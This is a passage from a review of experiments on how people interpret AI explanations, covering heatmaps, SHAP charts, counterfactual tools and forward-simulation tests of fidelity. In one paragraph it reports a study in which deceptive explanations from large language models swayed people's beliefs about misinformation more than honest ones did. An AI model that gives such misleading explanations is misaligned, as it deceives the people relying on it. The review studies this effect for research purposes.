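Each *f* is a smooth curve fitted to the data, so an effect can rise and then fall. If word length made no difference after accounting for colour and the other terms, *f*₂ would be flat. The "person" term allows for people who give high or low ratings to everything, and the "sentence" term allows for sentences that get high or low ratings overall. The model treats perceived importance as a position on a continuous scale, with cut-off points that convert it to a rating from 1 to 7. The full model also includes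 interactions between pairs of factors, such as a length effect that depends on the strength of the colour.

### What changed the ratings besides colour

Colour had by far the largest effect. Ratings rose with colour strength, except near the maximum. Five other factors also had statistically significant effects.

| Factor | Effect on importance ratings | *F* |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the word's colour in its sentence | Lower when other words have stronger colours | 4.44 |
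| Word length | Higher up to about eight characters, then lower again | 4.18 |
| Place in the study | Higher towards the end of the 150 sentences | 2.09 |
| Sentence length | Lower in longer sentences | 1.75 |
| Sentiment of the word | Lowest for slightly positive words, higher for strongly positive or negative ones | 1.62 |

The last column gives a test statistic, which was 729 for colour. It measures the strength of the evidence against a flat curve, not how many points a rating moves. The curves are on the regression model's continuous scale, which does not convert directly into points from 1 to 7. But the curve for colour covers a much wider range than any of the others, so people mostly followed the colours, and the other factors shifted their answers somewhat.

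Some of these effects probably have a visual cause. A longer word has a larger coloured area behind it, which may make it look more important, although this does not explain why ratings fell again after about eight characters. A longer sentence usually contains a wider range of colours, so any one word is less likely to look like the highest-scoring one. Suppose the lender explains the denial with coloured words and gives "card" and "mortgage" the same shade because the two balances have the same Shapley value. If the length effect carried over to this display, the applicant would tend to think the mortgage counted for more.

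The effect of rank suggests that people judged colours against each other instead of against a fixed scale, and their comments support this. One participant wrote that they rated a word 3 because it seemed to be the third darkest in its sentence. Someone who always used that rule would give the darkest word a 1, the lowest rating. Ratings may have risen during the study for a similar reason. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people held back high ratings at first in case stronger colours came later.

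The colours are a less likely explanation for the sentiment effect. Participants rated words like "horrible", which would matter to a person judging a review, as more important to the model than other words of the same shade. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people found it hard to judge what mattered to the model, and partly judged what would matter to themselves instead. One participant saw a strongly coloured full stop, could not think why a full stop would be important, and rated it 3.

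Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German, with 25 people, 3,750 ratings and a model that supposedly checked facts. Colour, word length, sentence length and place in the study again affected the ratings, but colour rank did not. Capital letters, grammatical role and the word's position in the sentence had significant effects in German but not in English. Words entirely in capitals received the highest ratings, other things being equal. German capitalises all nouns, so the researchers had more capitalised words to compare. Grammatical role may have mattered more because dates and numbers are useful for judging whether a sentence is factual.

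### Bar charts and corrected colours

Schuff and colleagues changed the display in two ways to reduce these distortions. The first was a bar chart, separate from the text, with one bar for each word. All bars have the same width, so a long word gets no extra area, and the top and bottom of the chart mark the highest and lowest possible values. The second was a corrected heatmap. They used the curves from their first experiment to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then weakened or strengthened those words' colours step by step until the predicted bias shrank. For example, a short word in a long sentence would get a stronger colour.

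A later experiment with 60 new participants compared the ordinary heatmap with corrected colours and with bars. Each person rated 50 sentences in each format, for a total of 9,000 ratings. The attributions now came from a real sentiment classifier and were calculated with Integrated Gradients. With the ordinary heatmap, word length and colour rank affected the ratings as they had in the first experiment, so these effects were not limited to random colours.

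Bars almost completely removed the effect of word length, but ratings still drifted over the course of the study. The corrected colours removed the drift but replaced the old length effect with a different one that was just as distorting. Neither display removed the effect of rank, even though the researchers had expected the fixed scale of the bars to help. Most of the other effects did not improve either. Ratings were lower overall with bars and higher with corrected colours, but no rating counts as correct, so this does not make either display more accurate.

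Another drawback of colour correction is that the corrected shades no longer match the attributions, so anyone who measured the shades precisely would recover the wrong values. The mismatch is deliberate and meant to give readers more accurate beliefs, but it can only do that for readers who resemble the people in the original experiment.

### Neighbouring words

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, repeated the basic design with 150 Wikipedia sentences and a fact-checking model. They analysed responses from 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw colours based on SHAP values. In both groups, word length, place in the study, capital letters and grammatical role again affected the ratings. In the random-colour group, however, sentence length and colour rank had no significant effect.

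Jacovi and colleagues also tested whether the colours of adjacent words affect how important a word seems. A reader probably treats "New York" as a unit, so a strong colour on "New" might make "York" seem more important too, an effect they call assimilation. A strongly coloured neighbour could also make a word seem less important by comparison, which they call contrast. They added terms to the regression model for the difference in colour between a word and its left or right neighbour, with separate curves for neighbours that formed a common phrase with the word and those that did not.

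With random colours, assimilation occurred when the left neighbour belonged to the same phrase and the word itself had a medium colour. Neighbours outside the phrase produced contrast. These effects were statistically weaker than the one for word length. The *p*-value was 0.038 for left neighbours in the same phrase and 0.049 for right neighbours outside it, the latter only just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

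The experiment with SHAP values also found both assimilation and contrast, but under different conditions. Right neighbours in the same phrase now produced assimilation for weakly coloured words and contrast for words with medium-strength colour. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the SHAP values of neighbouring words are related, whereas random colours are not. The two experiments are good evidence that a word's surroundings affect how people read its colour, but they are much less useful for predicting the direction of the effect in a particular sentence, which a designer would need to know to correct it.

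### Three charts of the same Shapley values

Charts are the usual way to display explanations for tabular data, such as a loan application. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared three common types.

A bar chart shows each feature's attribution as a separate bar starting from zero. A waterfall plot joins the bars end to end, leading from the model's average prediction to the prediction for this case. A force plot packs all the bars into one horizontal strip, with features that raise the prediction on one side and features that lower it on the other. Waterfall and force plots are meant to show that the attributions add up to the difference between the two predictions, which a bar chart does not show.

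In a waterfall plot, the denied applicant's score would climb from 0 to 2.67 with the missed payment, to 4.83 with the card balance and to 7 with the loan balance. The total is right, but the plot seems to show that an applicant with only a missed payment would score 2.67, when the model would give that person 0. Each step is an average over all orders of adding the features, and drawing the steps in one order makes them look like the model's own calculation.

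Collaris and colleagues recruited people with at least a bachelor's degree and showed them explanations of predicted house prices in Boston. Each person saw two of the three charts, one for each of two houses, and answered nine questions about each. Two were about which features mattered most, four about positive and negative effects, and three about the combined effect of several features. The first experiment had 267 participants after exclusions.

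The regression results imply that a typical participant would correctly answer about 87% of the questions about which features mattered most with a bar chart and 77% with a force plot. The force plot also did worse on questions about combined effects, but not on those about positive and negative effects, where even the bar chart produced only about 44% correct answers. The waterfall plot did about as well as the bar chart on every type of question, including those about combined effects, which it should have made easier. It had a small advantage on some questions when participants saw it second.

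A second experiment, with 279 new participants, used a waterfall plot redesigned to run from top to bottom and a force plot redesigned to put positive effects on the right, as the other charts do. Neither change produced a notable improvement. The force plot's weakness may be partly due to its horizontal layout, since the other two charts stack their bars vertically. Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend bar charts because they are simpler and work just as well. This recommendation concerns how easily people can read the attributions. No chart can give them more information about the model than the SHAP values contain.

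### Content and format in a cancer-risk tool

A chart can be hard to understand because of how it looks or because of what its numbers mean. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (revised in 2025), varied both. They explained predictions from QCancer, a British algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, with two attribution methods, SHAP and Occlusion-1. Occlusion-1 measures how much the prediction changes when one feature alone is set to a healthy reference value. For the denied applicant, the same method gives the earlier attribution (4, 0, 0).

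The participants read short descriptions of invented patients. One was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, difficulty swallowing and loss of appetite, whose predicted risk was 31.9%. Occlusion-1 attributed 30.8 percentage points of this risk to difficulty swallowing, 28.7 to age, 22.1 to indigestion, 17.7 to smoking and 11.3 to loss of appetite, and subtracted 2.2 for body mass index. These figures add up to 108 points, more than three times the predicted risk. The total can exceed the predicted risk because each figure measures the effect of changing one feature on its own, so anyone who reads the figures as shares of the risk will be misled.

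Some participants saw Occlusion-1 explanations as a chart, and others saw them as a list of short sentences. SHAP explanations appeared only as a chart, because the researchers could not find a manageable way to put an average over many combinations of features into words. Although the design is therefore not fully crossed, comparing the Occlusion-1 chart with the Occlusion-1 text still isolates the effect of format, and comparing the two charts isolates the effect of content.

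Rago and colleagues ran the experiment with 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Every participant saw SHAP charts and one of the two Occlusion-1 formats. The table gives their average ratings, from 0 to 10, of how well they understood the explanation.

| Participants | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

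Among the public, text scored about one point higher than a chart of the same values, while the Occlusion-1 and SHAP charts scored almost the same, so format seems to have mattered more than content. Among the medical students, text scored no higher than the Occlusion-1 chart. The students rated the Occlusion-1 chart somewhat above the SHAP chart, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their trust ratings were significantly higher for the Occlusion-1 chart, which is an effect of content. Rago and colleagues conclude that format is often the critical factor, but their results support this better for the public than for medical students.

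They also tested what participants had understood by asking them, on a new page, to choose among four descriptions of what a feature's percentage meant. One, correct for Occlusion-1, was the change in risk if the feature took its reference value. Another, correct for SHAP, was an importance based on different combinations of the other features. A third, wrong for both, was the portion of the risk associated with the feature.

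Medical students picked the correct description of Occlusion-1 in roughly 39% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The public did not do reliably better than guessing for Occlusion-1, and neither group did convincingly better than guessing for SHAP. The difference between the two methods was not significant in either group.

This result is striking because the answer had appeared on the previous page in slightly different words, and every explanation came with a note on how to read the percentages. Most participants could name the feature with the largest effect; 72% of the public and 86% of the medical students did so correctly for at least three of their four patients. They could find the biggest number in the chart or list, but many did not know what it meant. The preference for text was therefore about how well people felt they understood, and feeling more confident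 about the sentences did not reliably help them recognise what the sentences meant.

### Control over the explanation

Interactive tools let people choose which explanations to ask for. If the denied applicant cannot undo her missed payment, for instance, she could exclude that feature from a counterfactual tool's search for a route to approval. The tool would then show that she has to clear both balances. Experiments on whether such tools improve understanding have had mixed results. In many of them, people with the interactive version could also get more information than people with the static one, so any benefit might have come from the extra information.

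Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tried to remove this difference in a 2026 laboratory study in Karlsruhe, reported in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*. They asked 64 students of technical subjects to work out how a model classified artificial data. The features were labelled only with letters, so the students could not rely on what they knew about loans or diseases. Three features affected the outcome, while two others were related to each other but did not affect it.

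Everyone could choose among ten cases and generate sets of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked for 30 minutes. The tool's settings determined how readily it would change each feature and whether it could exclude one. The settings never changed in the fixed group, the system varied them in the random group, and the students adjusted them with sliders in the user-controlled group.

| Average result | Fixed | Random | User-controlled |
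|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-reported understanding (1–7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Satisfaction with explanations (1–7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Mental demand (higher is harder) | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Frustration (higher is worse) | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |
| Seconds per case | 65 | 114 | 52 |

The objective test covered which features affected the outcome, how the model would classify new cases and which change would reverse a classification. The three groups did about equally well, and their satisfaction did not differ significantly either. But students with fixed settings had a stronger sense of understanding the algorithm than students with sliders did. Kölmel and colleagues link this to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand complex systems. Alternatively, the sliders may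 have made students more aware of what they had not worked out.

Students who had the sliders selected more cases and generated more counterfactuals than the fixed group. They often excluded features, perhaps to simplify the task. They also found the work harder and more frustrating than the fixed group did.

The study found no significant difference in understanding between the groups, but with about 21 people in each, it could reliably detect only large differences, and the high average scores left little room for improvement. The groups had equal access to information but may not have seen the same information, because different settings produce different counterfactuals. Still, the results are evidence against the assumption that more control by itself gives people more accurate beliefs about a model.

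### Conclusions the explanation does not support

A reader can understand every detail of an explanation and still draw a conclusion that goes beyond it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment to measure how often this happens. They predicted a person's risk of chronic disease from seven health measurements, using logistic regression and a decision tree, which are both simple enough to inspect. This let them check the explanations against the models and rule out poor fidelity as a cause of misunderstanding.

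The 200 participants, all in the United Kingdom, each saw four explanations of one model:

- the model itself, as an equation with its coefficients or as a tree
- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a map showing how the prediction for one person would change as two of the features varied
- a counterfactual sentence describing the smallest change that would give that person a better result

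For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement, such as whether glucose was the most important feature, but not the other. For the bar chart, an example of the second kind was that raising someone's body mass index and insulin would increase the predicted risk. The bars show how important these features are, but not whether higher values raise or lower the risk. For the map, an example was that the two features on its axes were the most influential for this person. The researchers had chosen those two at random from the features the model used.

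Participants were better at judging what an explanation showed than at recognising what it did not show. The bar chart and the map were the easiest to understand, but they also led more people to accept or reject statements that the explanation gave no basis for judging. Fewer people made this mistake with the counterfactual and the model itself, although these were harder to understand. Participants who made the mistake were more confident in their answers than those who recognised the explanation's limits.

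The format of the test may account for part of this pattern. "Cannot infer" was always the right answer for one kind of statement and always wrong for the other. If an explanation looks clear, people may be more willing to choose "true" or "false". That alone would improve their answers to the first kind of statement and worsen their answers to the second. The format may also affect reported confidence, since someone who answers "cannot infer" may report less certainty just because the answer sounds uncertain. Even so, giving definite answers because a chart looks clear is a real risk outside the laboratory, where nobody offers a "cannot infer" option.

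Collaris and colleagues found the same kind of error with SHAP. When they asked how a predicted house price would change if a certain feature increased, 91% of participants expected the price to rise or fall in line with the feature's attribution. A SHAP value does not show how the prediction would change, as the denied applicant's card balance, with its share of 2.17 points, illustrated. Neither the force plot's redesign nor a clearer bar chart could have helped, because the data in the charts did not contain the answer.

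Experts make similar mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools and surveyed 197. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. According to Collaris and colleagues, a 2024 study by Moreira Cunha and Diniz Junqueira Barbosa found that SHAP's default charts can confuse even people with a mathematical background and a good knowledge of machine learning. In Collaris and colleagues' own combined data, participants who reported more knowledge of AI found the charts more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly. The effect was small and relied on self-assessed knowledge, but it gives no reason to expect that expertise will prevent misreading.

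### Prior beliefs

Some of these conclusions probably come from what people already believe about the subject. Collaris and colleagues suspect that their participants relied on common sense, such as the belief that more crime must lower the price of a house. A model trained on real sales may well have learned this, in which case the reader would predict correctly from what she knows about houses, even without seeing the explanation. If the model had learned something unexpected, relying on common sense would mislead her, and an explanation would be most useful in that case.

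The applicant could make this mistake about her card balance, since most people would assume that paying off a debt improves a credit score, and the balance's positive bar seems to confirm it. Misreading the bars and assuming that debt is bad both lead to the same wrong answer, so the answer alone is not enough to tell which caused it. Another possible cause is what Jacovi and Goldberg call social attribution, in which people supply the model with humanlike reasons.

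Experimenters can separate the effects of display and prior beliefs by using material about which people have no beliefs. The Karlsruhe study did this for features by using letters, and giving a full stop a random colour does something similar for words. The evidence that prior beliefs distort how people read a heatmap is still weaker than the evidence for visual effects. Schuff and colleagues found a significant effect of a word's sentiment in only one of the two experiments that tested it, whereas word length mattered in all three of their experiments and in the replication. Participants' comments do show that some people let their own opinions affect their ratings. Schuff and colleagues suggest that such beliefs differ more from person to person, which would make an average effect harder to detect.

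For the same reason, one display is unlikely to correct them for everyone. A lender could hide the feature names, but an applicant would learn nothing useful from being told that "feature B" counted against her. A warning beside the chart might do more. Xuan and colleagues recommend stating an explanation's limits and adding a second explanation that covers what the first leaves out. But readers may not absorb a warning, since many people shown the cancer-risk tool did not absorb a short note on what the percentages meant.

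Adding a second explanation changes the content as well as the display. For example, the lender could also tell the applicant that clearing her card balance alone would not change her score. This would directly contradict her assumption, which a better-drawn chart of the same Shapley values would not do.

### Inattention

Careless readers can also misread a clear explanation, so researchers usually try to exclude them from their results. Schuff and colleagues hid three trap sentences in the later part of their first experiment and replaced one participant who failed all of them. Collaris and colleagues excluded 17 of 284 people from their first experiment and 21 of 300 from their second. Rago and colleagues excluded five people who could not name the most important feature for any of their four patients. Kölmel and colleagues excluded six students who answered questions about the task incorrectly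 after a tutorial.

These exclusions make the remaining errors harder to attribute to carelessness. They also limit the results to people who were paid to answer questions about an explanation and had shown some attention to it. An applicant who receives a refusal letter may read it far more carefully because the decision affects her, or she may stop after the first line.

Participants who pass a check may still not read every question carefully. One question about house prices asked for the smallest set of features that would bring the price above a certain value, and very few people got it right. Collaris and colleagues rechecked the answers and found that 52% would have been correct if the question had not required the smallest set. Many participants had probably understood the chart but overlooked a word in the question. A researcher who looked only at the scores would have concluded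 that they did not understand how attributions add up.

Spending more time does not necessarily help readers. In the Karlsruhe study, the group with randomly changing settings spent 114 seconds on each case, compared with 65 in the fixed group, but did no better on the test. They may have spent some of that time looking for a pattern in the random settings.

The evidence that better displays help is clearest for perceptual errors, such as the one that equal-width bars removed. Putting the most important claim first and leaving out what readers do not need might also help inattentive readers, but none of these experiments tested that. Displays that are easy to understand also carry a risk, because Xuan and colleagues' participants inferred too much from the two they understood most easily, the bar chart and the map.

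## Tests that infer fidelity from what people predict, decide or report

Researchers ask people who have read an explanation to report how well they understand the model, use the explanation to make a decision, or predict what the model will do next. A good result on any of these measures does not by itself show that the explanation describes the model accurately, because each also depends on other things, such as how sensible the explanation sounds or how easy the model's output is to guess.

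### Ratings of trust and understanding

The simplest method is to ask people how far they trust or understand a model after seeing an explanation. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, warn that such ratings can mislead, because an explanation can make people falsely believe that they understand a system. They cite an experiment by the psychologists Langer, Blank and Chanowitz on "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but no content. Someone asked people at a photocopier to let them go first, sometimes adding "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone using a photocopier. People agreed more often when they heard this reason than when they heard none if the request was small, but it made no difference if the request was large.

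A lender could write an equally empty letter: "We refused your application because it did not meet our requirements for approval." This is not an acceptable reason under Regulation B, but an applicant might still prefer it to a refusal with no reason. If she rated it highly, we would learn nothing about the model from her rating, because the letter doesn't describe the model. The photocopier experiment is only indirect evidence that applicants would rate such a letter highly, since it measured whether people complied, not whether they felt they understood.

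Later experiments with AI show that empty or false explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some saw an AI prediction with a plausible but low-fidelity "bogus" explanation, and others saw the prediction alone. Participants mostly followed their own intuitions, and fewer of those who saw bogus explanations went along with the AI. But Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Whether a false explanation persuades people therefore seems to depend on the task and on how convincing the explanation sounds, neither of which shows how the model reasoned.

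Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of fidelity should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality. They argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This is slightly too strong, since partial knowledge can be enough to expose a false explanation. A loan applicant who never told the lender her income knows that "your income is too low" can't be why the model rejected her. But that knowledge would not let her confirm a true explanation, and most people who rate explanations in experiments know even less about the model than she does.

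### Decisions made with an explanation

Another approach is to give people a task, such as diagnosing a disease, and measure whether they do it better when the AI's advice comes with an explanation. This avoids relying on self-reports, but the result depends heavily on how good the advice is. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that the AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of people's accuracy. Seeing a prediction tended to help, but they found no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation helped further.

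Even a clear improvement in people's decisions would not establish that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its classification. The system highlights random content words when the classification is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People make better decisions because they trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the strange ones, but the highlighted text had no special role in any of the classifications.

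Suppose a model sorts 100 film reviews into positive and negative and gets 80 right. Its explanations highlight words when it is right and punctuation when it is wrong. Someone who accepts its answer when she sees words and reverses it when she sees punctuation will get all 100 right. If the pattern holds only 90% of the time, she will still get 90 right, 72 by accepting correct answers and 18 by reversing wrong ones. She can use the highlights to judge whether the model is right, but they give her no information about why it gave its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg admit that this case is extreme, but any tendency for explanations to look better when the model is right will have some of the same effect.

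Conversely, a faithful explanation can make decisions worse. The newsgroup classifier described earlier was usually right but relied on irrelevant words, so someone who saw a faithful explanation of a correct answer might sensibly reject it.

### Experiments with incorrect explanations

Some researchers have deliberately varied whether the explanation is correct, which seems a more direct way to study fidelity. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people with different levels of expertise to identify birds in photographs. Participants answered alone, then again after seeing the AI's answer and an explanation, so the researchers could tell whether the AI had changed their minds for better or worse. Some saw explanations in words and others saw example images. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer,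 Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the main result was that incorrect explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts.

*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) studied what people learn from incorrect explanations of correct advice. Each of 160 people classified buildings by architectural style with no help, the AI's advice alone, advice with a correct explanation, or advice with an incorrect one. Incorrect explanations made people perform worse both while working with the AI and when doing the task alone afterwards, and led them to adopt flawed reasoning. Cabitza and Natali (2024) report that misleading explanations of accurate advice also influenced people solving logic puzzles.

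These experiments are good evidence that the content of an explanation affects people's decisions, but an explanation they count as "incorrect" may still be faithful to the model. In *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison and colleagues give the example of an AI that correctly identifies a cerulean warbler but describes it as a small bird with a white belly and a grey head. They count the description as incorrect, which someone could check with a field guide without knowing anything about the model. If the classifier had mistaken a shadow for grey feathers and relied on them, the description would be faithful to the model despite being wrong about the bird.

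A model might correctly recognise a building's architectural style from the tour buses parked outside. An explanation that mentioned the buses would be faithful to the model, but a student who learned from it would do badly in an exam. Harm to students' later performance therefore doesn't measure whether explanations are true of the model, though it is a reason to care whether they are true of the subject.

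### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Asking people to predict the model's output comes closer to measuring fidelity, because the right answer is whatever the model does, even when the model is mistaken. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe two forms of this test, which both go back to a 2017 paper by Doshi-Velez and Kim. In forward simulation, a reader predicts the output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, a reader sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts what the model will do when the input changes in a stated way.

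The meaning of "counterfactual simulation" varies somewhat. Doshi-Velez and Kim's version asks the reader to find a change that would alter the output, and *Rules or Weights?* (2026) still uses it. Hase and Bansal's version is easier to run on a large scale, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses it to test explanations from language models. Language models can also take the place of the human reader.

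Jacovi and Goldberg describe forward simulation as a way to extend the agreement score for surrogates to explanations that don't produce outputs, such as heatmaps. A person uses the explanation to predict the model's output, and the score measures how well the explanation and the person together imitate the model.

In the credit model, suppose a reader sees the denied applicant's score of 7 and an attribution for each feature. She knows that the lender denies scores above 5, and she predicts each new score by subtracting from 7 the attributions of the features that are switched off. The table compares her predictions from the Shapley values (8/3, 13/6, 13/6) with those from the single-change attribution (4, 0, 0).

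| Change to the application | Model | From Shapley values | From single changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 3, approve | 4.33, approve | 3, approve |
| Card balance cleared | 7, deny | 4.83, approve | 7, deny |
| Loan balance cleared | 7, deny | 4.83, approve | 7, deny |
| No missed payment, card balance cleared | 3, approve | 2.17, approve | 3, approve |
| No missed payment, loan balance cleared | 3, approve | 2.17, approve | 3, approve |
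| Both balances cleared | 0, approve | 2.67, approve | 7, deny |
| All three changes | 0, approve | 0, approve | 3, approve |

She predicts five of the seven decisions correctly from the Shapley values and six from the single changes. Both sets of numbers are accurate, and her errors come from treating them as amounts she can subtract in any combination.

### How people can score well without learning from the explanation

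A reader who ignored the explanation and always answered "approve" would also get five out of seven, and the Shapley values led to that answer every time. An evaluator can fix this by using equal numbers of approvals and denials, so that giving the same answer every time is right only half the time.

Prior knowledge can also raise scores. A reader who already believes that lenders refuse people who have missed a payment and still owe a lot will get all seven right, even if the chart is blank. The problem is worse with image classifiers, because people can recognise a dog themselves and assume that the model did too. Hase and Bansal choose equal numbers of cases where the model is right and wrong, so that naming the true answer does not help. Testing people without the explanation first is also useful, since only an improvement on that baseline can be due to the explanation.

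In forward simulation, the explanation may leak the answer. For the denied applicant, a waterfall plot that ends at 7 reveals the decision to anyone who knows the cutoff. Hase and Bansal point out that LIME has the same problem when it is shown with the surrogate's predicted output. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes the extreme case, an explanation that encodes only the model's prediction. A red dot for "deny" and a green dot for "approve" would produce perfect scores in forward simulation without explaining the decision. The usual remedy is to explain some inputs and test people on others.

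### What Hase and Bansal found

Hase and Bansal took all these precautions in their experiment. They collected 2,166 predictions from students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from tabular data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the forward test, each student studied 16 examples of the model's behaviour and then predicted its output for new inputs. The student then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again, so any improvement should come from the explanations. In the counterfactual test, students predicted the model's output for altered inputs before and after seeing explanations for the original inputs. Half of the alterations changed the model's output.

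The experiment compared LIME, Anchor, "decision boundary" explanations, "prototype" explanations, and a composite of all four. Anchor finds a rule that almost guarantees the model's output whenever the rule applies. Decision boundary explanations show a series of edits that changes the output, and prototype explanations show a similar case.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy, film reviews | Change in accuracy, income |
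|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 |

The changes are in percentage points, from baselines of about 63% for film reviews and 71% for income. Only LIME's effect on the income task was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20 points. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test, prototypes improved counterfactual prediction by 9.5 points, with an interval from about 1 to 18. The two groupings involve 20 comparisons, so one significant result would be expected by chance even if no explanation helped. The prototype result also provides little evidence about post-hoc explanation, because the prototype method is itself a model that classifies by similarity and does not explain another model.

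The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its answer. Higher ratings were not reliably associated with correct predictions. For film reviews, accuracy was somewhere between 2.9 points lower and 5.2 points higher when students rated an explanation 5 instead of 4, and the range for income was similar. The composite was among the best-rated explanations for both tasks, although it raised accuracy on the income task by only 0.3 points.

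### Fidelity metrics and prediction

Colin and colleagues asked whether explanations that score well on a computed fidelity metric also help people predict a model's answers. They ran a larger experiment on three image tasks, with 1,150 participants before screening. One model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another sorted leaves into two botanical families, and a third confused kit foxes with red foxes. Each participant studied five images with the model's answers, predicted its answers for seven new images, and repeated this twice. Participants saw explanations only while studying, so the explanations could not reveal the answers during the test.

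They measure usefulness as accuracy after training with explanations divided by accuracy after training without them, combined over the three sessions. A value above 1 means the explanations helped. A control group saw heatmaps, made without the model, that marked eye-catching parts of each image.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
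| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Asterisks mark methods that did significantly better than no explanation. No method helped with foxes. Colin and colleagues take the control results as a sign that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the control group did slightly better than the baseline on leaves, and the other two differences are small.

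They then compared usefulness with scores on the deletion test and found no clear positive relationship. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative, and some of the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. According to Baer and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues likewise found no relationship between computed metrics and how well people classified images with an AI's help. Kares and colleagues compared three heatmap methods and found that which one was best depended on whether they used computed metrics, objective tasks or self-reports.

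Fidelity may still matter for prediction despite this result. Colin and colleagues compared only six methods on each task and measured fidelity with deletion, which has the problems with unfamiliar inputs described earlier. The methods' heatmaps also look different from one another, which could hide an effect of fidelity. For the foxes, Colin and colleagues suspect that the heatmaps gave people too little information to predict the model's next answer, because they showed which parts of the image the model used but not what it detected there. Rudin's heatmaps of a dog had the same weakness.

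### An experiment that sets correctness directly

Baer and colleagues avoided several of these problems by building explanations with a known level of correctness. They preregistered their hypotheses, sample size and main analysis before collecting data from 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree.

Participants saw a wavy line and were told it was data that an AI had sorted into class A or class B, though no AI was involved. The researchers generated each line as a random walk 200 points long, then added a peak for class A or a valley for class B, spanning 30 points at a random position. The random walk itself had peaks and valleys of similar size, so it was hard to tell which one mattered without help. A heatmap over the line highlighted the part that supposedly determined the AI's answer.

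For one group, the heatmap was centred on the correct 30 points. For the others, the researchers moved it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped those points. All the heatmaps looked similar and had the same amount of added noise. They marked a location but not a class, so they could not reveal the answer. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each prediction, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

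| Correctness of heatmap | Participants | Mean accuracy | Difference from 100%, in points (95% interval) | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | – | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | −6.6 (−14.8 to +1.7) | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The researchers had chosen 10 points as the smallest drop they would not want to miss. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive because its interval included both no difference and a drop of more than 10 points. Accuracy fell by 8.1 points between 85% and 70% (interval 1.9 to 14.2). It fell by only 1.9 points between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a drop of 10 points or more.

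Baer and colleagues see a threshold in these results, somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, below which further errors make little difference. A simpler possibility is that participants' accuracy could hardly fall further. At 70% correctness, they scored only 4.4 points above chance, so another 10-point drop would have put them below it. The two drops in accuracy down to that level, 6.6 and 8.1 points, are about equal, which would also fit a steady decline that stops at chance.

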